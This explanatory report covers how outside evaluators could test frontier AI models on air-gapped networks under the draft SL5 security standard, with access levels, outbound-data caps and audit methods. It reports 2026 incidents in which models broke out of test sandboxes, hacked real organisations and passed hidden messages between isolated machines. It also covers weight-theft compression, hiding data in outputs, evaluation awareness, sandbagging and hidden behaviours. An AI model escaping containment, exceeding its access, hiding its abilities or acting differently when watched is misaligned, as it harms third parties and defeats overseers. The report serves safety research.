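# Outside evaluation and safety research on AI models trained in air-gapped facilities

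## What an air gap is and what outside evaluators do

An air gap is the absence of any network connection between a set of machines and outside networks. Operators of military and industrial systems have long used air gaps to protect against attackers who work over the internet, and security specialists now propose them for the data centres where companies train the most capable AI models, called frontier models. The main worry is theft, because a trained model is a set of files and anyone who copies them has the model.

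Outside evaluators test such a model without working for the company that made it. Most of them do this over the internet, sending the model questions and tasks from their own offices and studying its answers. An attacker can use the same connection to send in commands and take out stolen files, and cutting it shuts out both evaluators and attackers. A developer that isolates a model to protect it therefore makes it harder for anyone else to check whether the model is dangerous or whether the developer's account of it is true.

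### Basic terms

Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model does well at its training tasks. A thief who copied the weights onto a few drives could run the model on rented computers the same week. Developers save the weights at intervals during training, and each saved copy is called a checkpoint. A tester who receives a model three weeks before its release, for example, is working with a late checkpoint, which may differ a little from the version customers get.

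A model's weights stay fixed while people use it, but its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes between input and output, change with every input. If someone asks a model for a fraudulent email, a researcher can look in the activations for a pattern that tends to accompany deceptive text. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, in text called a chain of thought. For example, a model asked to fix a broken program might first write that one function looks wrong and that it will test it.

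Elicitation means getting a model to show the most it can do. A model that fails a hacking exercise at the first attempt may pass once the tester gives it a command line and several more tries. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute (then called the AI Safety Institute), lists five methods: rewording the prompts, changing settings such as the randomness of the output, training the model further on similar tasks, bypassing its safeguards, and building software that gives it tools. Poor elicitation can make a dangerous model look harmless, and the institute admitted that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to reach the limit of a model's abilities.

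How much a tester can do depends on access. With black-box access, the tester sees only the model's outputs, as an ordinary chatbot user does. Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as the probability the model assigned to each word in its output. White-box access lets the tester inspect or change the internals, for instance by switching off part of the model to see which abilities disappear. Deeper access usually brings the tester's tools closer to the weights, which is why security teams resist it.

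### How an air gap differs from other barriers

An air gap leaves no permitted link to outside networks, whereas firewalls, sandboxes and training environments without live internet can all leave one in place. A firewall inspects traffic between two networks and blocks some of it, so its protection depends on its rules and the software that enforces them. A sandbox is a closed-off space on a computer where a program can run without touching the rest of the machine. The machine may still be online, so a program that breaks out of the sandbox may be able to reach the internet. A training environment without live internet limits what the model can reach during training, but the servers around the model may keep other links to the outside.

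Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft from a non-profit task force, describe an air-gapped network that may span several distant buildings joined by encrypted links. Machines inside the network can communicate with one another but have no connection to anything outside it. Outside data still comes in after screening in a separate staging area. They leave open whether anyone can secure the long-distance links against a hostile state. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) called "airgap" "an underspecified term" and preferred flexible network isolation. The complaint is fair, but flexible isolation is also vague and could include a firewall with a long list of exceptions.

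An air gap blocks remote attacks, but it doesn't prevent theft through a bribed employee or a tampered chip inside the facility. Thiergart and colleagues therefore add staff vetting, guarded buildings and supplier checks.

The "SL5" in the draft's title is the highest of five security levels set out in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Each level is defined by the strongest attacker a developer could expect to stop: an amateur at SL1, a professional making a moderate or untargeted effort at SL2, and criminal syndicates and insiders at SL3. SL4 is meant to withstand routine operations by the most capable state hacking organisations, and SL5 their top-priority operations. Thiergart and colleagues assume that an SL5 attacker has the equivalent of 1,000 people, expertise years ahead of what is public, and a budget of up to $1 billion.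 To defend against this attacker, they would put an air gap around the whole network on which a company develops, trains and internally uses its models, with a further isolated zone inside that network for the weights.

The task force wants companies to be able to reach this level by 2028 or 2029. The main case it considers is a company close to fully automating AI research that gets more value from using its best models internally than from selling them. Because the company would not release those models publicly, outsiders would have the fewest chances to examine them when the reasons to do so would be strongest.

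### Who the outside evaluators are and how they work

Some outside evaluators are independent organisations that specialise in testing, such as METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) and Redwood Research. Others are government bodies, and the UK AI Security Institute is among the largest of these. Academics also study frontier models, usually to answer a general scientific question rather than to judge a particular release. Auditors check whether a company has followed its own rules and the law. Their role is growing. An Illinois statute, SB 315, requires large developers to hire a third party for an independent compliance audit every year, and signatories to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to having qualified external evaluators test their models.

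Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, found that third-party evaluators have mostly tested checkpoints remotely before release, through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. The developer keeps the weights on its own servers and sometimes supplies a version of the model that does not refuse harmful requests, so that testers can measure the model's underlying ability.

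The work is quicker than most safety testing. The UK AI Security Institute estimated that a round of automated tests takes one to two weeks, including quality checks and the report. Manual elicitation takes about as long. Red-teaming, in which experts try to make the model do something harmful, can take several weeks. The institute thought the science was too new for any of these tests to certify a model as safe. It also thought that testers should ideally test a system repeatedly throughout its life, because a single test before release misses whatever happens earlier or later.

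Charnock and colleagues' central argument is that evaluators who test a model remotely, through an API, also cannot see how the company manages it: whether staff monitor the copies that work inside the developer, what those copies have permission to do, and what happens when an alarm goes off. In 2026 a few developers began to admit embedded evaluators, independent assessors who work inside the company with access to its systems, staff and documents. Testing through an API was still the norm late in the year.

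### The 2026 incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, along with four services that OpenAI did not name, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The models apparently did this to get the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking, according to the programmer and blogger Willison (2026). OpenAI conceded in its technical report that some early signals could have triggered a faster response.

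After the disclosure, Anthropic reviewed its own records. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three cases in which a Claude model had reached the internet during a test and then entered a real organisation's systems without permission. The cases were rare, accounting for six of 141,006 runs by the count Willison quotes, but they had gone unnoticed for months, the earliest since April. A wider search found a fourth. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left them online. The models were running without their usual safeguards, as is normal in tests of hacking ability.

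Accounts differ on how to interpret the models' behaviour, though they are compatible. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) stressed that the models seemed intent on finishing the assigned exercise and showed no sign of independent goals; one stopped its attack after identifying the account it had entered as unrelated to the exercise. Anthropic judged its models more harshly. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* quotes the company as finding "motivated reasoning" and a willingness to do harm for a narrow task, as well as a failure in the company's own operational security.

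Where the error occurred matters more for outside scrutiny. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reported that all four Anthropic cases happened in test environments built by the same outside partner. Anthropic responded by pausing external cybersecurity evaluations of its unreleased models. The UK AI Security Institute reported a separate incident in its own testing that August. Developers thus had a second reason to isolate their models, in addition to preventing theft: a model under test may itself do damage through any connection it finds.

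### OpenAI's offline training environment

OpenAI first responded by pausing some of its training for two weeks. It also began moving code written by its models into stronger sandboxes and redrawing its network boundaries so that, SecurityWeek reported, one compromised job could not by itself open a path to the internet. This work had not closed every path by 20 September, when another internal model got out.

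Huxiu's *OpenAI造了个“假互联网”，两个被隔离的AI竟靠CPU缓存暗中传话* (2026) gives the details. Researchers had asked the model to identify a person from biographical clues. Its search tool found nothing, so it looked for other ways out and discovered that the service for looking up website addresses could still reach the outside world. Through that service it contacted an external chatbot, asked it for the capital of France, received the right answer, and then passed on the clues. It never did identify the person. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. (KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, a Reuters story, dates the escape to 2 September, but the 11-day pause reported elsewhere fits 20 September.)

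OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes the company's new arrangements for models in development, which "may not yet have completed safety and alignment training". These models still need to practise searching and browsing to be useful later, so OpenAI saved and indexed a large body of web pages, and the models now practise on that offline copy. During this practice, the model's programs run in a restricted container inside a small virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system. Firewalls and access rules restrict the physical server beneath, and monitors watch for forbidden activity.

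OpenAI then set its strongest models to attack the arrangement. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training* that the effort used hundreds of billions of tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write. Some models escaped their virtual machines, and others passed messages between supposedly separate machines through timing differences in their shared hardware. The conditions favored the attacker. Huxiu notes that OpenAI handed over source code and configurations, started some trials with the sandbox already broken, and gave hints in most of the messaging tests. The isolation may therefore still hold in ordinary use. OpenAI said that it had repaired the flaws and that its models had found no easy exit that its monitors would miss, though it expects future models to find more flaws.

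OpenAI keeps outside links for collecting performance measurements, recording logs and checking users' identities, and says that it cannot currently disconnect completely. In one of the same trials, a model went through the firewall to the measurement service, which it had permission to use, reached a login component there that should have been off limits, and had it fetch outside web addresses. In *OpenAI开始断网训练最强模型*, written for the Chinese outlet QbitAI, 程 (2026) reports that the attackers found a flaw or a configuration error giving limited internet access in almost every one of these necessary services.

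OpenAI's offline training environment is therefore not an air gap. It has no live internet and sits behind firewalls and sandboxes, but its machines still have connections to the outside. OpenAI built it to contain a model, whereas the SL5 draft is mainly meant to prevent theft. The draft leaves measures specific to misbehaving models for a later version, though it predicts that the two sets of defences will overlap a good deal.

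The distinction affects how outside evaluators can get access to a model. OpenAI's rule governs what a model can reach during training, but it doesn't prevent the company from copying a checkpoint to a connected server and giving testers access through an API. Neither does Anthropic's decision on 9 October to cut live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which Constantin also reports. On an SL5 network, the API would have no outside connection. As of December 2026, no frontier developer has publicly described training a model on such a network or letting an outside evaluator into one.

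## What isolation rules would stop an evaluator from doing

The SL5 draft is detailed enough to show which parts of an evaluator's job could still be done on an air-gapped network. Developers don't have to follow it. The March 2026 text is version 0.1, as is the web copy that Thiergart and colleagues updated in June, which has 43 rules in ten groups. The rules supplement NIST SP 800-53, the US government's general catalogue of security controls, and cover only measures that take years to prepare, such as those involving buildings and chips.

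*The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, lists AI companies, national security officials, data centre operators, chip makers and security researchers among the project's participants. It does not list model evaluators as a group, and the draft has no rules specifically for them, so anyone planning an evaluation has to infer what would be allowed from the rules for staff, vendors and incoming data.

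### The layout of an SL5 site

Every machine on the network sits in a "Red Zone", a room built to ICD 705, the directive US intelligence agencies use to protect their most sensitive secrets. The walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken barrier with soundproofing and radio shielding. The room normally has no windows, and people enter through a pair of interlocking doors that admit only one authorised person at a time. Areas with no network path to protected information are called "Black Zones", and the same building can contain both kinds of zone.

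The air-gapped network connects these rooms, some of which may be far from the data centre. Thiergart and colleagues give offices in San Francisco as an example. They put every system that works directly on the weights inside isolated zones they call "weight enclaves". Training, fine-tuning (further training of a finished model), running the model and interpretability research (studying how a model's internals produce its behaviour) all happen there. Each enclave must fit in a single facility, and no network link may join two enclaves directly.

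An evaluator could still do ordinary question-and-answer testing, but would have to travel to a Red Zone to do it. The enclave boundary lets prompts in and answers out through an internal API, so staff elsewhere on the air-gapped network can use the model. For example, an evaluator in a shielded San Francisco office could question a model running in another state.

### Getting into the room

The ban on external connections ends remote testing and also cuts off anything the evaluator normally runs elsewhere, such as a second model that grades the answers or a server that hosts the test tasks. The evaluator has to bring these in or use the developer's equivalents. Tests that need the live internet can't run. Some could be replaced by tests on a saved copy of the web, like the one OpenAI built for training, but those can't show how a model deals with a real website that changes while the model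 is working.

Getting into the room is also difficult. Thiergart and colleagues define five levels of staff vetting, and only people at the highest level may enter a Red Zone unescorted. Everyone else, including vendors and staff at the second-highest level, needs a continuous escort from the highest level, and the developer logs everything they do. Two authorised people must be present at all times. If nobody else were working in the room, a two-week round of tests would take 80 working hours from each of two highly trusted employees. Developers have few such employees, so the availability of escorts could limit the length of a visit as much as the tests do.

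Providing an escort may not be enough to let an evaluator work. The US Department of Energy (2024) instructs escorts at its headquarters to keep visitors in sight at all times and to make sure they do not observe classified computer processing. A plumber can work under that rule, but an evaluator has to observe what the computer does. A developer that copied this practice would need to explicitly allow evaluators to see the model's outputs.

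The other way for an evaluator to get access is to pass the vetting. Applicants fill in a private version of the questionnaire for US security clearances, and people at the highest level are screened again every 13 months. The obligations increase with each level. People at the third level must limit second jobs and report foreign contacts, and the fifth level adds restrictions on work after leaving. These terms are awkward for a professor with a university post, or for an organisation that tests the models of several competing developers.

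The June revision may make this easier. The SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening* ties vetting to unescorted access to weight enclaves, which might allow lighter checks on evaluators who stay on the wider network. It also describes vetting people through either a formal partnership with a government or the private five-level scheme. The government route gives the strongest assurance but may require new laws.

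The draft bans wireless devices, cameras, microphones and video conferencing from Red Zones, so phones and personal laptops stay outside. An evaluator who sees a strange result can't call a colleague or photograph the screen. This slows the work and leaves the main record of each test on the developer's machines. In a later dispute over what the model did, the evaluator may have to rely on the developer's logs.

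### Bringing the tests in

In the staging area, software checks all outside data for "adversarial content", meaning material designed to corrupt or manipulate a model. Anything suspicious stays in quarantine until a person has reviewed it. Thiergart and colleagues explicitly apply this rule to evaluation data, along with prompts, code and images.

The rule is poorly suited to safety testing because many safety tests consist of adversarial content. For example, the software must catch jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. If an evaluator brings 500 jailbreak prompts to test those safeguards, a good detector should flag all of them. Reviewers could release the prompts, but the draft has no exemption for tests, so the evaluator would need to agree on one with the developer before the visit.

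Screening also makes it hard to keep a test secret. The developer's reviewers may read the questions before the model sees them, and under the draft, developers would also keep samples of any adversarial content they detect to improve their detectors. Evaluators often want to withhold their questions because a developer that has seen them can train the model to pass, deliberately or by accident. After screening, evaluators would have to treat the questions as known to the developer and write new ones for the next model.

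The developer has good reason to be careful, though, because a state that had broken into an evaluator's office could hide an attack in a test file and let the evaluator carry it across the air gap. Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available detectors can't reliably stop a sophisticated attacker, so they add human review and physical separation.

Evaluators could therefore still run prepared tests, after a delay. Red-teaming depends more on improvisation, since testers adjust each attack to the model's previous answer. Prompts that a tester types inside the room don't pass through the staging area. However, the draft also treats jailbreak attempts in a model's inputs as malicious code, so the internal defences might block the tester's prompts or raise an alarm. The evaluator would again need an exemption, ideally one that leaves the model's own safeguards on so that the test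 still measures them.

### Running code near the weights

The rules for code are much looser outside the weight enclaves than inside them. On the wider network, people and models can run experimental code without a full human review if it stays in a confined environment with few privileges. Evaluators could use such an environment to test AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with software tools. The evaluator's software would send each prompt through the internal API, receive the model's next action and carry it out on a practice machine. Many current elicitation methods, such as giving the model tools and extra attempts, would still be possible.

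A weight enclave may run only code that the developer has tested and cryptographically signed. The signature becomes invalid if anyone changes the code, and the AI chips themselves must reject code without a valid signature. The developer must also prevent anyone from stealing data by combining permitted operations. For example, one approved program might copy a block of numbers into memory and another might write that memory to an output file. Thiergart and colleagues suggest having the chips enforce an approved order of operations, or bundling operations together and checking the whole bundle for leaks.

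Evaluators could still fine-tune models, but more slowly. To test whether a little extra training would unlock a dangerous skill, they need a training program inside the enclave. The developer can test and sign that program once. After that, evaluators mainly need approval for each new set of training examples.

Interpretability research would suffer most, because the draft bans interactive coding environments inside weight enclaves. Researchers in this field usually work in a notebook, a program in which they run a few lines of code, look at the result and decide what to try next. Under the draft, every code change must be tested and signed before it runs. A researcher might normally try 20 variations in an afternoon, each prompted by the one before. If each approval took two working days, the same work would take eight weeks. The draft sets no time limit for approvals, so a developer could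 make this delay much shorter or longer.

The developer's own researchers would face the same ban, so they would have a strong reason to build flexible tools that need signing only once. Outside researchers could use those tools too, but a tool built for the developer's questions may not suit an outsider who suspects a problem the developer has not considered.

### The cap on outbound data

A frontier model's weights are far larger than the text it produces, so a connection can be slow enough to make stealing the weights impractical and still carry the text. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* set out this argument in 2024. Anthropic already limits outbound data in this way, according to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025).

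In the SL5 draft, hardware at the boundary of each weight enclave limits how fast data can leave. An attacker who took over every computer inside still couldn't send the weights out any faster. Developers are supposed to set the limit themselves, low enough that theft would take unacceptably long, given the size of their model and the attackers they expect.

Suppose a model's weights fill 1 terabyte and a cap on the connection's speed makes copying them take a year. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so an evaluator using that connection could transfer at most about 32 kilobytes a second.

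An evaluator who runs 10,000 tests might produce a 200-kilobyte transcript from each, or 2 gigabytes in total. Transferring the transcripts out of the enclave at 32 kilobytes a second would take about 17 hours.

Activations are far bigger. If the model has 100 layers (the successive stages of its computation) and each layer produces 16,384 two-byte values per token, one token generates about 3.3 megabytes of activations, compared with roughly 4 bytes of text. A million tokens generate 3.3 terabytes, which would take more than three years to send. The activations for a single 200-kilobyte transcript would take about two months.

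| Data leaving the enclave (illustrative) | Size | Time at 32 kilobytes a second |
|---|---|---|
| One detector score per token, for a million tokens | 2 megabytes | about 1 minute |
| One layer's activations for one token in each of 10,000 transcripts | 328 megabytes | about 3 hours |
| 10,000 full transcripts | 2 gigabytes | about 17 hours |
| The model's weights | 1 terabyte | 1 year |
| All activations for a million tokens | 3.3 terabytes | over 3 years |

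Text can therefore leave the enclave, but researchers have to analyse internal data inside it. They can still send out their results or a small sample of the data. For instance, a detector that reads the activations for signs of deception could run inside the enclave and send out one score per token.

The draft does allow larger transfers between enclaves on encrypted drives. A developer might move activations to a second enclave this way, but it would be unlikely to give the drive to an evaluator, because a drive that can hold 3.3 terabytes of activations could also hold a full copy of the weights. Text that crosses the boundary is still on the air-gapped network and needs a separate review before the evaluator can take it home.

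Thiergart and colleagues say the cap works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs that need to cross the boundary. Otherwise, the developer needs other controls. The SL5 Task Force kept this condition in its June update. It matters especially for small models. If the weights filled only 20 gigabytes, a cap that protected them for a year would delay the same 10,000 transcripts by more than five weeks.

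#### Compression and competition for bandwidth

A thief can compress the weights before sending them, so a safe cap on outgoing data has to be lower than the weights' full size suggests. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, tested a method that divides the weights into small groups and replaces each group with the closest match from a short list. The thief sends only the list and a record of which entry replaces each group, then uses some extra training to recover lost performance. The method shrank a model with 1.5 billion weights about sixteenfold, and the model's score on a broad knowledge exam fell by only 1.6%.

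They estimate that attackers could compress a model's weights 16-fold to 100-fold, though the evidence for the upper end is weaker. They suggest that even 160-fold compression may be possible for a model with 70 billion weights, but they base this on how closely the compressed weights matched the originals, which doesn't show how well the stolen model would work.

In the illustrative case, sixteenfold compression would cut the time needed for theft from a year to 23 days. To restore the full year, the developer would have to lower the cap to about 2 kilobytes a second, and sending out the 10,000 transcripts would then take 12 days. If the developer planned for hundredfold compression, sending them out would take 73 days.

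Evaluators can also compress their data. A common program, gzip, reduces most text to about a third of its size, as Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) note in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*. Methods that use a language model to predict each next word can reduce it to about a tenth, because predictable words take very little space to store. That would cut the 12 days to a little over one and the 73 days to about a week. Rinberg and colleagues reduced text to about 3% of its size by first having a model rewrite it more briefly, but a rewritten transcript is poor evidence of what the evaluated model wrote.

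All these times assume that nobody else is using the connection. At 32 kilobytes a second, the enclave can send out about 2.7 gigabytes a day, or roughly 700 million tokens of text. A company that had automated much of its research could easily want all that capacity for its own work. If evaluators received 5% of it, their uncompressed transcripts would take two weeks to send at the original cap. An agreement on access should therefore reserve a share of the bandwidth for them.

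Competition for bandwidth could also keep evaluators from seeing the model's reasoning. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that developers save bandwidth by removing the chain of thought from answers before they leave the enclave, or by sending out only combined results. An evaluator might then learn that a model refused 98 of 100 dangerous requests without seeing why. If the missing reasoning showed that the model had recognised the test and decided to behave well, the refusals would be weaker evidence of how it behaves outside tests.

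The draft offers this only as an option, and evaluators have a good argument against it because their transcripts are small enough to export with the reasoning included, unless the cap is very low or their share of it is tiny. If space is short, signed software inside the enclave could search the reasoning for signs of evaluation awareness and send out only the relevant passages. Evaluators would have to trust the software not to miss anything important.

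A cap also does little to protect small secrets, such as passwords or a short description of a new training method. An attacker who controls the model's servers can hide information in ordinary answers by slightly changing their wording. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) tested a detector that checks whether each answer is one the model would normally have given. The detector quickly caught cruder attacks, but some attacks that hid only a few hundredths of a bit in each token went undetected for 250 responses.

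At 0.03 bits a token, the 10,000 transcripts could carry nearly 2 megabytes of hidden data. That is far too little to contain the weights of a 1-terabyte model, but it is enough for a long technical document, so developers have a reason to inspect the text that evaluators take away.

### Open questions that affect outsiders

The SL5 Task Force's *Open Questions* lists problems the draft leaves unsolved, several of which would determine what evaluators can do. The task force doesn't know whether private vetting can keep out agents of the most capable states. If it can't, governments may have to decide who gets in, and developers could no longer admit evaluators on their own. The task force also hasn't settled how to vet people who aren't US citizens. That could exclude foreign academics and complicate access for the UK AI Security Institute, which now tests American models.

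Most of the technical questions concern deeper access. It is uncertain whether chips can enforce approved sequences of operations for work as varied as fine-tuning and interpretability. If they can't, developers might allow only a few fixed procedures near the weights. It is also uncertain whether long-distance links can be made secure. The task force is mainly concerned with training across several sites, but insecure links could also prevent evaluators from working in the San Francisco office and force them to work at the data centre.

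There is also no reliable way yet to detect adversarial content. Until detection improves, evaluators should expect human reviewers to read some of their tests, and developers can't be sure that a test file is harmless. The task force has not set specific bandwidth limits, so evaluators can't yet calculate how much data would leave a real site.

The draft also lets a company's chief security officer or site security manager certify that its rooms meet the standard. The task force asks whether this gives meaningful assurance compared with government approval. An outside evaluator might need to know that the model stayed isolated throughout a test, but under the current draft, all the evidence that the rooms are secure could come from the developer.

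## Deciding how much access a safety claim needs

On an isolated site, every extra kind of access requires something, such as a week of an escort's time, a signed program or a share of the outgoing bandwidth. An evaluator who asks for everything may wait a long time, but accepting whatever the developer offers may lead to tests that could never have found the problem. It is better to write down what the developer claims about the model, work out what observation would prove the claim false, and ask for the least access that could produce that observation.

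The wording of a safety claim affects whether an evaluator can test it. "The model is safe" is too vague to test, but an evaluator can design a test for "This version, with its refusals removed, can't guide a beginner through making a chemical weapon" because it specifies a version, a user and a task.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, also recommends matching access to the task. Rerunning a developer's tests requires the model and a record of the methods, while trying new methods requires more hands-on use. The Forum recommends giving assessors "only the minimum information necessary". Developers have an interest in keeping that minimum small, so evaluators should check whether the access offered would let them detect a false safety claim.

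### Model access, information and time

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three parts. Model access runs from black-box to white-box. Information covers the training data, how the developer deploys the model, and the developer's internal test results and safeguards. Time is how long the evaluator has with the model.

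Charnock and colleagues found that most evaluators had only black-box access, limited technical information, and days rather than weeks for testing. The UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The EU code of practice treats at least 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

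The code asks for "appropriate" access without spelling out what that means. To fill the gap, they propose three access levels:

| Level | Model access | Information | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, with checkpoints, a version that doesn't refuse, the chain of thought, and a switch for the safety filters | System prompt, topics left out of training, statements about internal tests, details of safeguards | Minor updates and low-risk models |
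| AL2 | Adds fine-tuning, word probabilities and control over how the model picks words | Adds detailed descriptions of internal test methods | Large jumps in ability |
| AL3 | Adds activations, custom training objectives, and gradients (which show how small changes inside the model would alter its output) | Adds full internal test reports and a breakdown of the training data | Release decisions that depend on the result |

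AL1 and AL2 include at least 20 working days of access, and AL3 includes more. The week with Sonnet 4.5 would not have met even the lowest level. The levels are a proposal, and Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that the code can be read in other ways.

One kind of access can partly make up for a lack of another. Word probabilities give a more precise estimate from fewer runs, which helps an evaluator who has little time. They also add little data to export, since at two bytes per token they would make a transcript about 50% larger. The developer may still object, because detailed probabilities can reveal a model's size and design. Some gaps in access can't be filled this way. A backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour, is very hard to find from outputs alone, even for someone who has seen all the training data.

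### How sure an auditor can be

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) start with a conclusion and ask how far other people could rely on it. Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) apply to a whole company as well as its models.

| Level | Time and access | Example of a conclusion | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; black-box access and some internal information | Three weeks of tests found no evidence that the model can reliably help with novel cyberattacks | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; any deliberate concealment |
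| AAL-2 | Months; grey-box access, internal records and staff interviews | The auditor reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | Problems in areas not sampled; secret training runs |
| AAL-3 | Years; white-box access to all models and authority to examine anything | The company has no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Deception that involves compromised monitoring or hardware |
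| AAL-4 | Continuous; hardware checks, short-notice inspections and several independent teams | The company is complying with agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a floor for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They roughly estimate the cost at $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million a year for higher levels. They thought AAL-3 might become feasible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, if serious investment began at once.

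An air gap makes the top level even harder to achieve, because a site that takes months to vet visitors can't offer short-notice inspections unless the inspectors have been vetted in advance.

They also warn of "portfolio blindness", where an auditor examines a company's best-known model properly but misses a riskier one. This is a serious danger in the case the SL5 draft addresses, where a company keeps its best models for internal use, because a sound audit of its public chatbot would reveal little about those models.

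### Why outputs alone can mislead

Much of the argument for giving evaluators access to more than a model's outputs comes from *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024). An evaluator can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so testing can reveal a problem but can't rule one out. The choice of questions also biases the result. Asking the model to explain its answers doesn't help much, because an explanation may not match the computation that produced the answer.

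With white-box access, evaluators can also use gradients to find inputs that make the model fail, including gibberish that no human tester would think to type. They can fine-tune the model to see whether a suppressed ability comes back, and they can look for concepts in its activations. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter users by agreeing with their politics. If a classifier reading the activations can't tell whether a user is conservative or liberal, the model probably isn't adjusting its answers to the user's politics. This argument holds only if the classifier is good, since a weak one would find nothing either way.

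They add two categories that are useful on an isolated site. "Outside-the-box" access covers documents, code, data and internal findings, roughly what Charnock and colleagues call information. "De facto white-box" access lets an evaluator run any analysis on the model but not copy its weights. An air-gapped developer could offer this in principle, though the SL5 draft's rules on signed code would slow the evaluator's work.

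Authors define the labels differently. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as white-box access, while Charnock and colleagues count most of it as grey-box. An access agreement should therefore list the operations the evaluator may perform. The developer would need that list anyway to decide which programs to sign.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the necessary minimum because it gives concrete evidence about the actual system, works on any kind of model, and is "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system would behave in practice. That guarantee holds only if the model behaves the same way in tests as it does in use.

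#### Evaluation awareness

Recent models sometimes recognise that they are being tested and change their behaviour, which researchers call evaluation awareness. According to the forum post *where we are on evaluation awareness*, Apollo Research saw so much evaluation awareness in early checkpoints of Claude Opus 4.6 that it doubted it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

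Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that evaluators now need to see inside models because some may recognise a test without writing it down. An evaluator who can read a model's chain of thought will catch only the cases where the model writes that it seems to be in a test. When Anthropic examined its Mythos Preview model, it found written signs of evaluation awareness in 0.8% of cases and unwritten signs, detected in the activations, in 6.5%. A different tool, which turns activations into written explanations, found unwritten signs 16% of the time.

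These figures are less reliable than they look, because nobody has an independent record of when a model has recognised a test. A detector might be responding to something else, such as an artificial-sounding scenario. Asking the model is no better because, as *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) points out, the question "Does this look like a test?" itself suggests a test.

Experiments that change the model's reasoning are more convincing. In a project with OpenAI, Apollo Research removed the passages in which the company's o3 model speculated about being tested, and the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. Inserting such passages lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. So o3 behaved better when its reasoning mentioned a test, and an evaluator who relied on the original results would have underestimated how often it acted covertly without such reasoning.

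In this experiment, the researchers had to edit the chain of thought and let the model continue from there. Ordinary black-box access doesn't allow this, but it involves only text and needs no access to activations. On an SL5 network, that text could pass through the internal API. Apollo Research's strongest evidence therefore supports a request for only this fairly modest level of access. Evaluators need activations when a model recognises a test without writing anything down.

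### Whether internal access improves the answer

Experiments on models with known faults give mixed support for white-box methods. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country, and to deny it when asked. An AI investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses. With ordinary chat, its guesses included the right answer 35.5% of the time. The best tool, which used a second model to write many varied openings for the target to continue as plain text, raised this to 58%.

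White-box tools did worse than black-box tools. On the models that were easiest to audit, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, but they gave little or no help on harder ones. One technique meant to make the models more honest cut overall success to 22.3%. The investigator often failed to use the tools well or to tell useful signals from noise, so a skilled human might get more out of them. Still, deeper access doesn't necessarily give better answers. The best black-box tool needed permission to send the model raw text outside the usual conversation format, which many chat services don't allow.

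Fine-tuning has better support. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) studied sandbagging, in which models hide their abilities during tests. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed unless the prompt contained a password. Another team had 160 person-hours to identify which ones were sandbagging by reading transcripts, trying different prompts and running detectors on the models' activations. It classified only one of the five correctly. The detectors caught one of the sandbagging models but also raised false alarms, partly because the first team had taught some honest models odd habits such as using double negatives.

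The second team then had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. It sometimes improved the honest models too, so the team still classified only two of the five correctly. These errors hardly matter for a claim about what a model can do, because the evaluator needs to know how well the model can perform, not why it underperformed. Taylor and colleagues caution that a model that sandbags on its own may be harder to fix than one trained to respond to a password.

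Steering, which means changing a model's activations while it runs, also looks useful. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* describes a model that researchers trained to write its code in a particular style whenever it recognised a test. Steering made it write as it would in ordinary use, even when there was an obvious sign of a test. The researchers worked out the change using a copy of the model from before this training, so they didn't need to study the finished model to find it. They tested only one harmless habit, though, and a deceptive model might not respond as well.

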